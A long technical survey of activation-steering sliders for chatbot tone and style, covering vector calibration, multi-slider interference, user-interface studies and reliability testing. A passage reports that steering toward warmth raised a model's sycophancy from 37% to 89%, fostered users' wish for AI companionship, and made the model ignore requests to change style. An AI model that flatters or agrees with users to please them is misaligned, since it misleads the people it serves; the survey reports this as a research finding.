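Later work, including the feature tests by Arad and colleagues, confirms that a label can be a poor guide to a feature's effect. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts into autoencoder features and found that the feature for the intended concept was almost never among the top 20. The shared sweet spot for steering strength looks less general. Subbiah and colleagues tuned each trait separately and still couldn't produce some of them without making the text incoherent, and Ramp found that the same strength had very different effects on different concepts.

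Steering has had mixed results in reducing bias. *Shifting Perspectives*, by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, tuned eight vectors on BBQ, the bias test that Anthropic had used, and improved results by 12.8% on BBQ but only 1% on StereoSet, another bias test. Apple's *DSO*, which studies models that process images, reports that existing steering methods perform poorly when the goal is equal outcomes for different groups. It instead trains the intervention with reinforcement learning and lets users choose how much to reduce bias.

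### When more strength means something else

The calibration above assumes that a strength between two tested strengths behaves like them. In November 2026, Hewitt showed that this assumption can fail completely. He disputed two ideas that often accompany the linear representation hypothesis: that a longer vector means more of the same feature, and that adding two vectors gives both features.

For the first idea, he trained one direction and four strengths together. At each strength, the model performed only one of four tasks, a different one each time. One of the tasks was to write answers with a negative tone. For the second idea, he trained two vectors that each steered the model well on a separate task. When he added them, the model did a third task unrelated to either.

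A toy example shows how the layers above the steering could produce this. Let *x* be the reading along the steering direction, and suppose that three neurons start to respond when it passes 1, 2 and 3. If later layers combine them as

$$f(x) = \max(0, x-1) - 2\max(0, x-2) + \max(0, x-3)$$

then *f* is 0 at *x* = 1, rises to 1 at *x* = 2, and is back to 0 from *x* = 3 onward. A behavior that depends on *f* appears in the middle of the slider and nowhere else. In the same way, a neuron that responds only when two readings add up to more than 1 can stay inactive for each of two vectors alone and respond to their sum.

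Hewitt trained his vectors to behave this way, so his experiments show that the behavior is possible, but not how often it happens. A difference-of-means vector might never do it. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that an average of activations is no more "natural" than a trained vector, and that anyone who disagrees should define "natural". He also accepts that some directions may really be linear. His reply counts against the hypothesis as a general rule, but a provider needs to know how often the behavior happens, and the existing sweeps are more reassuring about that. The personality scores rose steadily with strength, and the vectors that Panickssery and colleagues made worked as expected in both directions. For a vector made from contrasting examples, more strength probably does produce more of the trait until the text starts to break down.

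The provider can't deduce the control's range from the vector, so it has to test every position users can choose. This is practical for a slider with five stops but impossible for a continuous one. A person should also read a sample of answers at each stop, because a judge model that scores only formality wouldn't detect that the answers had become gloomy at +1.

### Several sliders at once

Two sliders that each work alone can interfere with each other when used together, because their vectors overlap. Researchers measure overlap with the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" in a small Llama model, and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic".

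Suppose each vector has length 1 and the user sets both sliders of a pair to strength 5. The push toward "concise" is then 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 2.75, because the "expert" slider cancels almost half of the original 5. The push toward "casual" is 5 + 0.46 × 5 = 7.3. If the calibrated limit for "casual" is 6, the user has exceeded it even though both sliders are within their ranges. Unequal lengths add to the problem when the provider doesn't rescale the vectors. At one layer, the longest of the trait vectors that Ghasemi and colleagues compared was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, and would have dominated any sum.

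Adding the vectors at different layers doesn't fully solve this, because a vector added at an earlier layer changes the activations at later ones. van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, compared merging vectors with adding them at separate layers. They used a 7B Llama 2 model and five behaviors, including agreeableness, anti-immigration views, wealth-seeking and myopia (preferring rewards now to larger ones later). When they merged the five vectors into one, which they tried in eight ways, only myopia still changed substantially in the intended direction. The merged vector generally had the opposite of the intended effect on anti-immigration views. When they instead added each vector at its own layer, from 11 to 15, myopia and wealth-seeking responded about as well as when each was steered alone. The effects on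 anti-immigration views and agreeableness were weaker and erratic, and at low strengths agreeableness changed in the wrong direction.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders* handles the changed activations in training. It trains the second vector on activations that the first has already shifted by random amounts, the third on activations shifted by the first two, and so on. The test was to raise extraversion and neuroticism while lowering agreeableness, on a scale of 1 to 5:

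| Measure | No steering | Vectors trained separately | Vectors trained in sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion (raise) | 3.50 | 3.62 | 4.20 |
| Neuroticism (raise) | 2.88 | 3.10 | 4.10 |
| Agreeableness (lower) | 4.00 | 3.61 | 2.62 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9.95 | 27.16 | 14.54 |

Training in sequence worked much better, but perplexity still rose by 46%, close to the paper's 50% limit. The safe strength for each trait falls as more traits become active, so the maximum for one slider depends on the settings of the others. A range that the provider measured for formality alone is too wide once the user also turns up warmth.

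ORBIT rotates the activations instead of adding a vector to them. At each token, the software checks which of the chosen traits the activations point away from. It then takes the part of the activations that lies in the space spanned by the trait vectors and turns it toward those traits, without changing its length or altering the rest of the activations. A judge model scored each tone from 0 to 10. The table gives the geometric mean of the improvements, averaged over all combinations of five tones. The geometric mean for a combination is negative unless every chosen tone improves.

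| Model | Method | One tone | Two tones | Three tones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Addition | 2.52 | 0.44 | −0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ORBIT | 2.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Addition | 3.31 | 1.18 | −0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ORBIT | 3.30 | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Addition | 2.54 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ORBIT | 2.94 | 0.92 | 0.24 |

Rotation worked better than addition with two and three tones on every model, but most of the effect disappeared with either method. Rotation is also awkward to connect to a slider because it always turns the activations all the way. Only the size of an optional extra push can be adjusted.

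Subbiah and colleagues got similar results with pairs of writing preferences. Across five variants of addition, the average trait score fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100. Adding each vector at its own layer and full strength gave coherence scores of 40 on Qwen and 48 on Llama, far below their threshold of 75. Scaling the vectors to equal length and averaging them kept the text coherent but usually weakened the traits. With four preferences at once, most variants no longer produced the requested styles at all. Deng (2026) also reports in *GEMS* that models collapse when software adds several directions without constraints, and traces the collapse to two independent causes.

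Kang and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that plain addition works if each vector has its own well-chosen layer and strength and the vectors are nearly at right angles. Their vectors for output language and conciseness mostly met that condition, and on one Qwen model the combination worked for most languages. On average, though, it generally did worse than asking for a brief answer in the language. One answer they list as a success, to a question about vaccination and herd immunity, is ten words of ungrammatical German that never mention herd immunity. The separate layers may explain part of the disagreement with Subbiah and colleagues, who chose between only two layers and moved a vector by a single layer when two vectors clashed. But this kind of combination relies on a search over layers and strengths for every model and attribute, as *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages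 and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) points out.

### Presets instead of free combination

A provider that lets users combine sliders freely has to test the combinations, because it can't infer their effects from tests of each slider alone. Five sliders with five positions each allow 3,125 settings. Testing each setting with 200 requests requires 625,000 answers for every new model, before any tests in other languages, compared with 1,600 for eight presets.

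With presets, the provider can also leave out pairs of traits that cancel each other, such as "concise" and "expert", and lower the strengths where two traits overlap. For a preset called "patient tutor", it could use a single vector made from examples that are warm, simple and encouraging at the same time. That would leave only one strength to calibrate, but none of these studies compared it with adding three vectors.

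Users lose some freedom this way, but the provider can restore some of it with one intensity slider per preset. Van der Weij and colleagues did something similar when they multiplied all five of their vectors by the same number. Because agreeableness moved the wrong way at low settings, the provider would have to measure every trait in the preset at each slider position, not just the strongest.

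## Designing the interface

Presets make a control easier for the provider to test, but users still have to find the setting they want and notice when it's wrong. Few studies have tested steering with ordinary people, and several of those were small. They suggest that sliders save effort, but not that people feel more in control with a slider than when typing a request.

### A slider, paired choices or learning from the conversation

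Bo and colleagues presented *Steerable Chatbots* in November 2026 at UIST, a conference on user interfaces. They first tested steering without users, on five open-weight models and five preference dimensions, such as budget to luxury. Each model had its own usable range of steering strengths. They also combined steering with prompting, as people would in practice, since anyone who sets a slider still has to type a question.

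They then built three chatbot interfaces:

- SELECT has a slider that the user sets directly.
- CALIBRATE shows pairs of answers, asks which one the user prefers, and works out the strength from the choices.
- LEARN adjusts the strength according to what the user writes during the conversation.

The case for paired choices is that people may not know whether they are a +40 or a +70 on luxury, but can usually say which of two restaurant suggestions they prefer. The simplest rule for turning choices into a number halves the step each time. (It serves here as an illustration, not as a description of CALIBRATE.) The setting *s* starts at 0. In round *k*, the software shows one answer steered 100/2<sup>*k*</sup> above the current setting and one steered the same distance below it, then moves to the one the user picks:

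$$s_k = s_{k-1} + c_k\,\frac{100}{2^k}$$

Here *c<sub>k</sub>* is +1 if the user picks the more luxurious answer and −1 if they pick the cheaper one. A user who picks the more luxurious answer, then the cheaper one, then the more luxurious one ends at 50 − 25 + 12.5 = 37.5. Three choices can distinguish eight settings.

This rule is quick, but all the later steps together add up to less than the first one, so a user who picks the "wrong" answer in the first pair, perhaps because it names a favorite restaurant, stays on the wrong side of zero. The provider could repeat the first comparison with a different question, or show the result as a slider and let the user correct it. *Choice Vectors* (Watson et al., 2025) also uses choices between two options to capture preferences with little mental effort, and feeds the results into steering vectors.

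### What 14 people can show

In their user study, Bo and colleagues had 14 people try the three steering interfaces and a chatbot they could control only by prompting. The study used four tasks and the model gemma-2-9b-it. Bo and colleagues compared the preferences people stated with the answers they got. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published correlations, assuming each person contributed one value per interface.

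| Interface | Correlation of stated preference with output | 95% interval | Match in direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SELECT (slider) | 0.46 | −0.09 to 0.80 | 86% |
| CALIBRATE (paired choices) | 0.59 | 0.09 to 0.85 | 86% |
| LEARN (from conversation) | 0.26 | −0.31 to 0.69 | 57% |
| Prompting alone | 0.11 | −0.45 to 0.61 | – |

The order is plausible, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the interfaces. Even the gap between CALIBRATE and prompting alone could be chance. With 14 people, 86% is 12 and 57% is 8, which is close to the 7 expected from coin flips.

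For CALIBRATE, the correlation between steering strength and output was only 0.04. The answers matched people's preferences fairly well, but apparently not because higher settings produced stronger effects. People also typed requests, and their wording may explain some of the match. The 0.04 figure is as uncertain as the others, but it's a reason not to treat 0.59 as proof that calibration found the right strengths.

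Satisfaction, perceived control and likelihood of use did not differ significantly between steering and prompting, but the study may have missed smaller differences. With 14 participants who each tried every condition, it could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations.

Perceived persistence, the impression that a preference stays in force as the conversation continues, did differ significantly. The baseline was at a disadvantage here because it had no saved preferences. Many commercial chatbots let users save a standing instruction, which would also persist. The baseline also gave no help with writing prompts, and a 9-billion-parameter model follows instructions less well than the models most people use. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline was weak. The study therefore supports steering over a plain text box on a small model, but it does not show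 how steering would compare with a good settings page.

The interviews are probably the most useful part of a study this size. Participants valued control, ease of use and transparency to different degrees, so they preferred different interfaces. A provider could offer paired choices to people who don't want to think about numbers and still show the resulting slider setting to those who do.

### Sliders that suggest what to change

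The writing tool DimSteer is designed to help writers who may not know what to ask for. Mallavarapu and Gu tested it with 16 people, who revised five drafts by prompting and the same five with sliders, using the same small Qwen model for both. The sliders for an urgent message to colleagues were "urgency", "formality" and "directness", and those for a thunderstorm scene included "dissonance".

| Measure | Prompting | DimSteer |
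| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per draft (mean) | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Revisions per draft (median) | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Mental demand, 1–7 (median) | 5 | 2 |
| Frustration, 1–7 (median) | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success, 1–7 (median) | 6 | 6 |
| Gave more sense of control | 7 people | 9 people |
| Preferred for own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

All 16 participants found the sliders less mentally demanding. They made slightly more revisions in less time. All agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One participant had wanted a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable but couldn't find a word for it until the "dissonance" slider appeared.

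Yet the group split evenly on which tool they would use for their own writing. Those who preferred prompting valued being able to say anything, and one wrote, "I have the freedom to explain what exactly I want." This is partly a result of the study's design. DimSteer also accepts typed instructions, but the researchers wanted to measure the sliders' effect separately, so they told participants to rely on the sliders. Several participants asked for both sliders and typed instructions.

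The experiment also changed two things at once, replacing typing with sliders and prompting with steering. Sliders that inserted phrases into the prompt might have saved just as much effort, but nobody tested them. Mallavarapu and Gu also checked whether a language model could suggest equally good slider labels. Eight other people compared sets of labels without knowing where they came from. They judged 81% of DimSteer's labels useful and 84% of the language model's. They judged more of DimSteer's labels both useful and unexpected (29% against 17%), and chose its set in 21 of 32 comparisons. Finding directions in the activations may therefore produce more unexpected suggestions, but a provider could get many useful ones without it.

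Participants were mostly young, and all had experience with prompting. People who rarely use chatbots might gain more from ready-made suggestions or find the extra controls confusing.

### Personas before panels of sliders

*Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs*, a 2025 design study, aimed to make steering usable for laypeople. The researchers started from the view that existing steering interfaces overwhelm newcomers with too many features and possible prompts. They built their interface on Ember, which Goodfire has since withdrawn, using the smaller of Ember's two Llama models. They ran two phases of user research and tested the design during development and at the end.

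Their main finding was that laypeople got the most value from steering when they used it to create personas for particular uses. This fits the engineering case for presets. Users can recognize when a "patient tutor" preset would help, but with separate controls for "warmth", "simplicity" and "encouragement", they would have to work out what a good tutor needs.

The researchers also worked on the blank-slate problem, in which a user faces an empty screen and doesn't know where to begin. A persona gives the user a starting point to adjust. Their interface simplified the controls and put responses side by side so users could see what steering does.

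Such comparisons matter more when the software is slow. DimSteer took about 15 seconds on a modest GPU to produce a draft for each new slider position, so dragging the slider back and forth was more like sending a series of requests. DimSteer partly compensates by showing sample text for each end of the slider before the user moves it. A provider with a few fixed presets could write or generate good examples in advance and show them instantly.

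### How many positions people can tell apart

A slider needs only as many positions as users can distinguish. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked 190 people to rate text steered toward six emotions and collected more than 7,000 ratings. The text came from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, steered at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Moderate strengths of around 0.15 reliably made the target emotion stronger while keeping the text easy to understand.

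The effect of steering strength varied widely between emotions, however. By partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, strength had an effect of 0.62 on perceived disgust and 0.54 on fear, but only 0.04 on surprise. More examples would not necessarily have helped, because the surprise vector came from 5,839 samples and the disgust vector from 881. If a "surprise" slider had eight positions, readers could hardly tell their outputs apart. The provider should let people compare neighboring positions and merge those they can't distinguish, even if a judge model scores them differently. In this study, the correlation between people's and the model's ratings of text quality was 0.78 on average, but ranged from 0.16 to 0.99 in individual conditions.

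Warmth seems easier to divide into steps. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues trained a vector that makes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more or less "relationship-seeking". The model's behavior ranges from cold and formal to warm, with jokes and claims of having feelings. In a test with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with the vector's strength, and coherence did not decline significantly. The main trials used five strengths from −1 to +1.

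They also compared a steering scale with a series of graded prompts, which few studies have done. A judge model scored relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Each unit of steering strength raised the score by 2.39 points, while the equivalent step in the wording of a prompt raised it by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. This suggests that steering can cover a wider range, but the comparison involved three different models. A steeper scale also doesn't necessarily give finer control, and the prompted models were slightly more coherent. Graded prompts can produce disappointingly small steps, as they did with GPT-4o, but the Claude result suggests that the right model can make up much of the difference.

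### The setting people like at first

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the steered model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person a steering strength, so the trial shows how people react to a setting but not which setting they would choose.

People liked moderate warmth best, rating the model most engaging at +0.5 and less so at +1, although it was still coherent there. The maximum setting on a warmth slider can therefore be a worse choice for most users even when the text passes every quality test. The slider's starting point also depends on the provider's unsteered model. By the judge's scores, the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the steered Llama at +0.28, so a slider on such a model would start closer to the setting people liked best.

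Warmth also became less appealing over time. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. They never rated the warm versions significantly more helpful. Someone who saves a setting after trying a slider for five minutes, or after picking between paired choices on a setup screen, is choosing when warmth is most appealing. An interface could ask again after a few weeks, showing two answers to a recent question, one at the saved setting and one at zero.

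Another reason to invite people to reconsider is that users of the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness on a 100-point scale when the week's conversations ended, and more interest in seeking AI companionship in future. A month of use didn't measurably improve their emotional or social health compared with the cold versions. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more developed a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. That estimate relies on the researchers' own way of classifying people and isn't a diagnosis of dependence, but it's a good argument against making the warmest setting the default.

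### What the label promises

A slider's label implies that moving the slider will change the named trait and little else. DimSteer's users generally found the labels accurate, with a median rating of 5 out of 7 and no ratings below the midpoint. They were less sure that the sliders changed *only* what the labels described. Those ratings ranged from 3 to 7, and the median of 4.5 was not significantly above the midpoint.

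Readers can see some side effects, such as longer text, but not others. As Kirk and colleagues increased relationship-seeking from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%. A user who turns up "warmth" would probably expect friendlier wording, not a chatbot more likely to agree with a bad business plan. The provider should try to make a vector without this effect. If some of it remains, the label could read "Warmer (may agree with you more)". The label should also show where the control applies. DimSteer finds new directions for every prompt, so "formality" in a team announcement and "formality" in an emergency message can be different controls with the same name.

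Some providers might prefer to show a meter of the model's predicted traits. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested one with 80 people who each wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. The software estimated each trait from the activations at the end of the instructions and displayed the results as a circular chart. About half of the participants saw the chart.

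The predictions people made before seeing any chart differed significantly from the software's readings for 11 of 15 traits. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the software measured. People may be bad at predicting what their prompts do, but the readings may also have been inaccurate. Karny and colleagues checked the readings against instructions that a language model had written to express each trait at five levels. The intended level explained most of the variation in the readings for empathy but only 34% for hallucination. They didn't check the readings against the participants' actual conversations.

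The chart didn't measurably affect how often people revised their instructions, what kind of chatbot they ended up with, or how well they thought they could predict its behavior. But people who saw it trusted their chatbot slightly more afterward (5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13), and most wanted to use the chart again. The difference in trust was barely significant, and the change in trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. A provider shouldn't take users' enthusiasm for a display as evidence that they understand the model better. An inaccurate meter next to a slider may only make people more confident in a bad setting.

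### Showing, editing and resetting

LEARN matches people's preferences poorly, which is a reason to make learned settings visible. Suppose a user asks for cheap hotels for a student trip, and the software sets a lasting preference for budget options. If the setting is hidden, the user will see only that later restaurant suggestions are unexpectedly cheap. The interface could instead show "Set to budget because you asked for cheap hotels" and offer to keep the setting, change it or use it for this trip only.

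Users can't reliably tell what the software has learned. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants talked to a model with no memory of earlier conversations. Among them, those who had a warm version rated it 13 points more personalized than those who had a cold one. People can evidently mistake a friendly tone for personalization, so asking them whether a chatbot "remembers" their preferences is a poor test of whether it does.

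A visible setting also has to do something when the user changes it. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found that chatbot users' satisfaction exceeded their sense of control by 0.72 standard deviations. It recommends measuring the two separately and checking whether corrections persist across turns and sessions. DimSteer's results support this advice, since its sliders greatly reduced effort but people disagreed about how much control they had.

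DimSteer's most popular safeguard was a view that highlights how the current draft differs from the original. Thirteen of the 16 people used it while working with sliders, and nine kept it open throughout. They evidently wanted to check what a slider had done before accepting it. Five people created their own slider, a sign that the suggested ones didn't cover everything.

One click resets DimSteer's sliders to zero. The software also stores each draft it has produced, so returning the sliders to an earlier position brings back the same text. Language models choose words partly at random, so without the stored drafts, a user who returned to zero could get a new draft and wrongly blame the slider for the differences. In a chatbot, where earlier steered answers can influence later ones, the button could offer "Reset for new answers" and "Reset and rewrite the last answer" to make clear how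 far back the change goes.

### When the prompt contradicts the slider

A user who has set the warmth slider to its maximum may later write, "Just give me the facts." If the slider works by adding an instruction to the prompt, the model receives both instructions and will often follow the newer, more specific one. A steering vector keeps pushing the output toward warmth whatever the user writes.

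Kirk and colleagues tested this by simulating users who asked for a different style in the middle of a conversation, with requests such as "talk to me like we're close friends". Models given their personality by a prompt changed style when asked, and their scores moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on the 10-point scale. The steered model's score moved by less than 0.25. This suited the researchers, who didn't want participants to undo the experiment. For someone using a tone slider, it would mean that the chatbot no longer followed ordinary requests to change its style.

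The test used strengths of ±1.5, outside the range used in the main trials, so moderate steering may let the prompt influence the output more. No user study has established how much influence people want the prompt to have. DimSteer's participants had to rely on the sliders, so that experiment did not address the question.

For style settings, a direct request should usually override the slider. If the user asks for a blunt answer, the software could switch off the warmth vector for that answer and show "Warmth paused for this reply". The software would need a way to detect the conflict, perhaps a small model that compares the request with the active settings. It would sometimes get this wrong, and the notice lets the user correct it.

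But the rule fails for the low-income woman in Bo and colleagues' example. If asking for a treat switched off her budget vector, the system would again recommend the restaurant she can't afford. Her budget is a lasting constraint, unlike a preference about tone, so the provider has to decide for each slider whether a conflicting request should replace the setting or combine with it.

If the slider and the prompt are meant to work together, the vector must be weak enough for the prompt to have an effect. The provider can test this by prompting for the opposite of the slider's setting at every position and recording how much the answer changes. If "give me the facts" no longer makes a difference at +2, the slider's upper limit for everyday use should be below +2, even if the text is still fluent.

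## Testing whether the control works reliably

A user control is reliable if the same setting moves the same trait in the same direction for every user, request, and supported language, and throughout a conversation. A good average doesn't establish this, because a formality slider can raise average formality while making 70% of answers more formal and 30% less formal, the opposite of what the user chose.

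Researchers first measured this problem in 2024, using multiple-choice questions and small models. Later studies have added free text, changing conditions and long conversations, but rarely all three together.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study how a vector's effect varies from one input to the next. They made difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they took the score the model gave to the answer showing the trait and subtracted the score of the other answer. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results, whose slope they call "steerability".

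An invented example with two questions shows why the average can mislead:

| Preference for the trait (invented data) | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength +1 | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question A | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Question B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The average rises steadily, but on question B the control has the opposite of its intended effect. The same happened on almost half of the questions in several of the 40 datasets.

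Part of the variation came from the format. Tan and colleagues made A the trait answer as often as B, so the vectors shouldn't have favored either letter. Some still worked much better when the trait answer was A, and others when it was B. Balancing the examples is necessary but doesn't guarantee a vector without this bias.

They also added instructions to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked well without these instructions mostly worked with them too (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the effect was weaker on average. Vectors tended to transfer less well when the instructions had changed the model's normal behavior a lot. This is a drawback for a slider, since people use it to get behavior the model doesn't normally show.

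A negative slope doesn't always produce a visibly wrong answer. If the model gives one answer a much higher probability than the others, a small shift in the wrong direction won't change its choice. The share of negative slopes therefore probably overstates how often a user would notice a reversal.

### Warning signs in the training examples

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) investigates why steering is unreliable. Across 36 datasets of the same kind, steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the questions, from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. This supports the 2024 result but doesn't show whether it holds for newer models, because this study also used Llama 2 7B.

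One study compared seven ways of prompting the model when making the vectors. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no method clearly did better than the others. Steering tended to work better when the activation differences from individual training examples were closer in direction to their average.

The three pairs in the earlier formality example had differences of (3, 5), (4, 3) and (2, 4). Each has a cosine of at least 0.96 with their average, (3, 4). If the differences were instead (9, −2), (−4, 6) and (4, 8), the average, and therefore the steering vector, would be the same, but the cosines would be 0.41, 0.33 and 0.98. Given Braun and colleagues' results, the provider should expect more reversals in the second case, because most of the examples don't share a single direction.

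The check takes seconds and doesn't require generating any text. If the differences point in different directions, the trait's name may cover several traits, as "professional" can, and the provider can test each one separately. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* argues that a fixed vector is too simple for traits that the model doesn't represent along a straight line.

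A good result on this check is still weak evidence that a slider will work. Braun and colleagues found that measures of how well a vector separates the two groups of examples predicted steering success. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), which covers 50 behaviors, including personality traits and style cues, later found that they did not. The two studies cover different behaviors, and a tone slider is closer to the style cues in the second. The provider can use these measures only to reject a vector early.

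### The same method on other models

A method that works on one model can fail on another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the model's predictions at different layers. It helped the first Llama model, on which its inventors had tested it, but did little for most others and made some slightly worse.

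The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, replace examples in a prompt. A model that sees five word pairs such as "hot, cold" will usually continue by giving antonyms. These methods condense the examples into a vector, so the model does the task without seeing them. The table shows for how many combinations of model and task the vector recovered a given share of the accuracy that five examples produce.

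| Method | At least half the accuracy | At least 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer found | 69% | 35% |

Searching for the best settings helped a lot, but nearly half of the combinations still fell short of 90%. Vectors for tasks may behave differently from vectors for tone, so these percentages may not apply to a tone slider. Tan and colleagues found that traits that were easy to steer on Llama were mostly easy to steer on Qwen too (rank correlation of 0.77), so a trait that was steered successfully on an old model is worth trying on a new one.

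### What multiple-choice tests miss

Most of the evidence on reversals comes from the model's choice between two tokens, but users read whole answers, which can go wrong in ways that such a choice can't reveal. Multiple-choice tests can also make a vector look worse than it is. Panickssery and colleagues would have discarded their sycophancy vector had they looked only at multiple-choice results.

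*Beyond Multiple Choice*, published at the language-processing conference EACL in 2026, tested steering on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. The tests used 13 models from three families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers made each vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts. Steering controlled topic, sentiment and readability in models of all sizes, a better result than the multiple-choice studies might suggest.

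The smallest Llama model shows how the results depend on strength. These are averages for news summaries:

| Strength | Sentiment (higher is more positive) | Reading difficulty (lower is simpler) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | −0.55 | 6.69 |
| −1 | −0.30 | 6.52 |
| 0 | −0.08 | 6.00 |
| +1 | 0.20 | 4.94 |
| +2 | 0.79 | 5.40 |

Sentiment rose at every step. Reading difficulty fell until +1 and then rose again, so a user who moved a "simpler" slider from +1 to +2 would on average have got harder text. The scores were also about twice as spread out at +2 as at +1.

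The made-up facts that appeared at high strengths (above 2) tended to match the setting. With positive sentiment turned up, a summary sometimes included good news that wasn't in the article. Readability steering caused less of this, probably because simpler wording doesn't need different facts. A multiple-choice test would count the sentiment setting as a success because the model prefers the positive option.

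The study reports average scores but not how many individual summaries moved the wrong way. It therefore shows that steering can work in free text, but doesn't show whether reversals are as common there as in the multiple-choice studies.

### One setting under changing conditions

Researchers often choose the best strength separately for each experiment. A product can't do that, because the user sets the slider once and then asks about many things. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, come closest to this situation. They choose one strength for each method on practice questions, keep it fixed, and apply three tests, which they call gates:

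1. **Control:** The average probability of the target answer must be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Accuracy must also rise by 0.05, and results must not vary too much between questions.
2. **Usefulness:** Accuracy on unrelated benchmarks may fall by at most 2 percentage points.
3. **Robustness:** When the conditions change, the probability of the target answer must stay at or above 80% of its original value, even in the worst condition.

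The changed conditions include a role for the model to play, options labeled 1 and 2 instead of A and B, a Chinese translation, and questions in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Ding and colleagues report full verdicts for two steering methods on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using questions about refusing requests. None of the eight combinations of method and model passed the first of the three gates. The table shows the results for difference of means.

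| Model | Unsteered | Steered | With a role | With new labels | In Base64 | Lowest share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 83% |

The robustness verdicts are less informative than they look because Base64 caused the worst result in all eight combinations, and few people write to a chatbot in Base64. With the role or the new labels, every combination kept at least 92%. The Base64 scores are also close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two options, so these small models may have failed to decode the questions.

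A weak control can also pass the third gate. Gemma was the only model to pass, but its steered score started at just 0.58, so falling to chance lowered it by only 17%. Qwen kept 92% of its score with a role or new labels, but the remaining 0.61 was slightly below its score without steering. A better measure is the steering effect, which is the steered score minus the unsteered score under the same condition. If the effect falls from 20 points to 2, the control has stopped working, even if the steered score has hardly changed.

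Providers should copy FaithSteer-BENCH's fixed setting and pass marks, which the researchers chose before the final test. The benchmark's questions are all multiple-choice, so providers have to replace them with ordinary requests. They also need to test each language, because steering in SteerScope usually kept its intended effect in other languages but did more damage.

### Long conversations

In a long conversation, the model's earlier steered answers become part of its input while the software continues to add the vector. In experiments, the effect has sometimes built up until the text became incoherent and sometimes faded as the context grew.

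Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered Qwen3 8B through conversations of 20 turns on five AxBench concepts. Their own method, CCS, starts from an average difference and removes the parts that also vary among other concepts, such as topic or writing style. They chose all settings on the first answer. The table shows the share of answers that both expressed the concept and stayed fluent:

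| Method | First answer | Last answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCS | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT (changes several layers) | 52% | 37% |
| Difference of means | 36% | 10% |

Difference of means failed because the model got stuck repeating itself. CCS expressed the concept slightly more often at the end than at the start (98% against 95%), so its losses were in fluency. The system prompt kept the text fluent but gradually lost its influence. This is one of the few results that favor steering over prompting in a situation users would often face. But the test covered five narrow concepts and one small model, and a provider could repeat its instruction at every turn.

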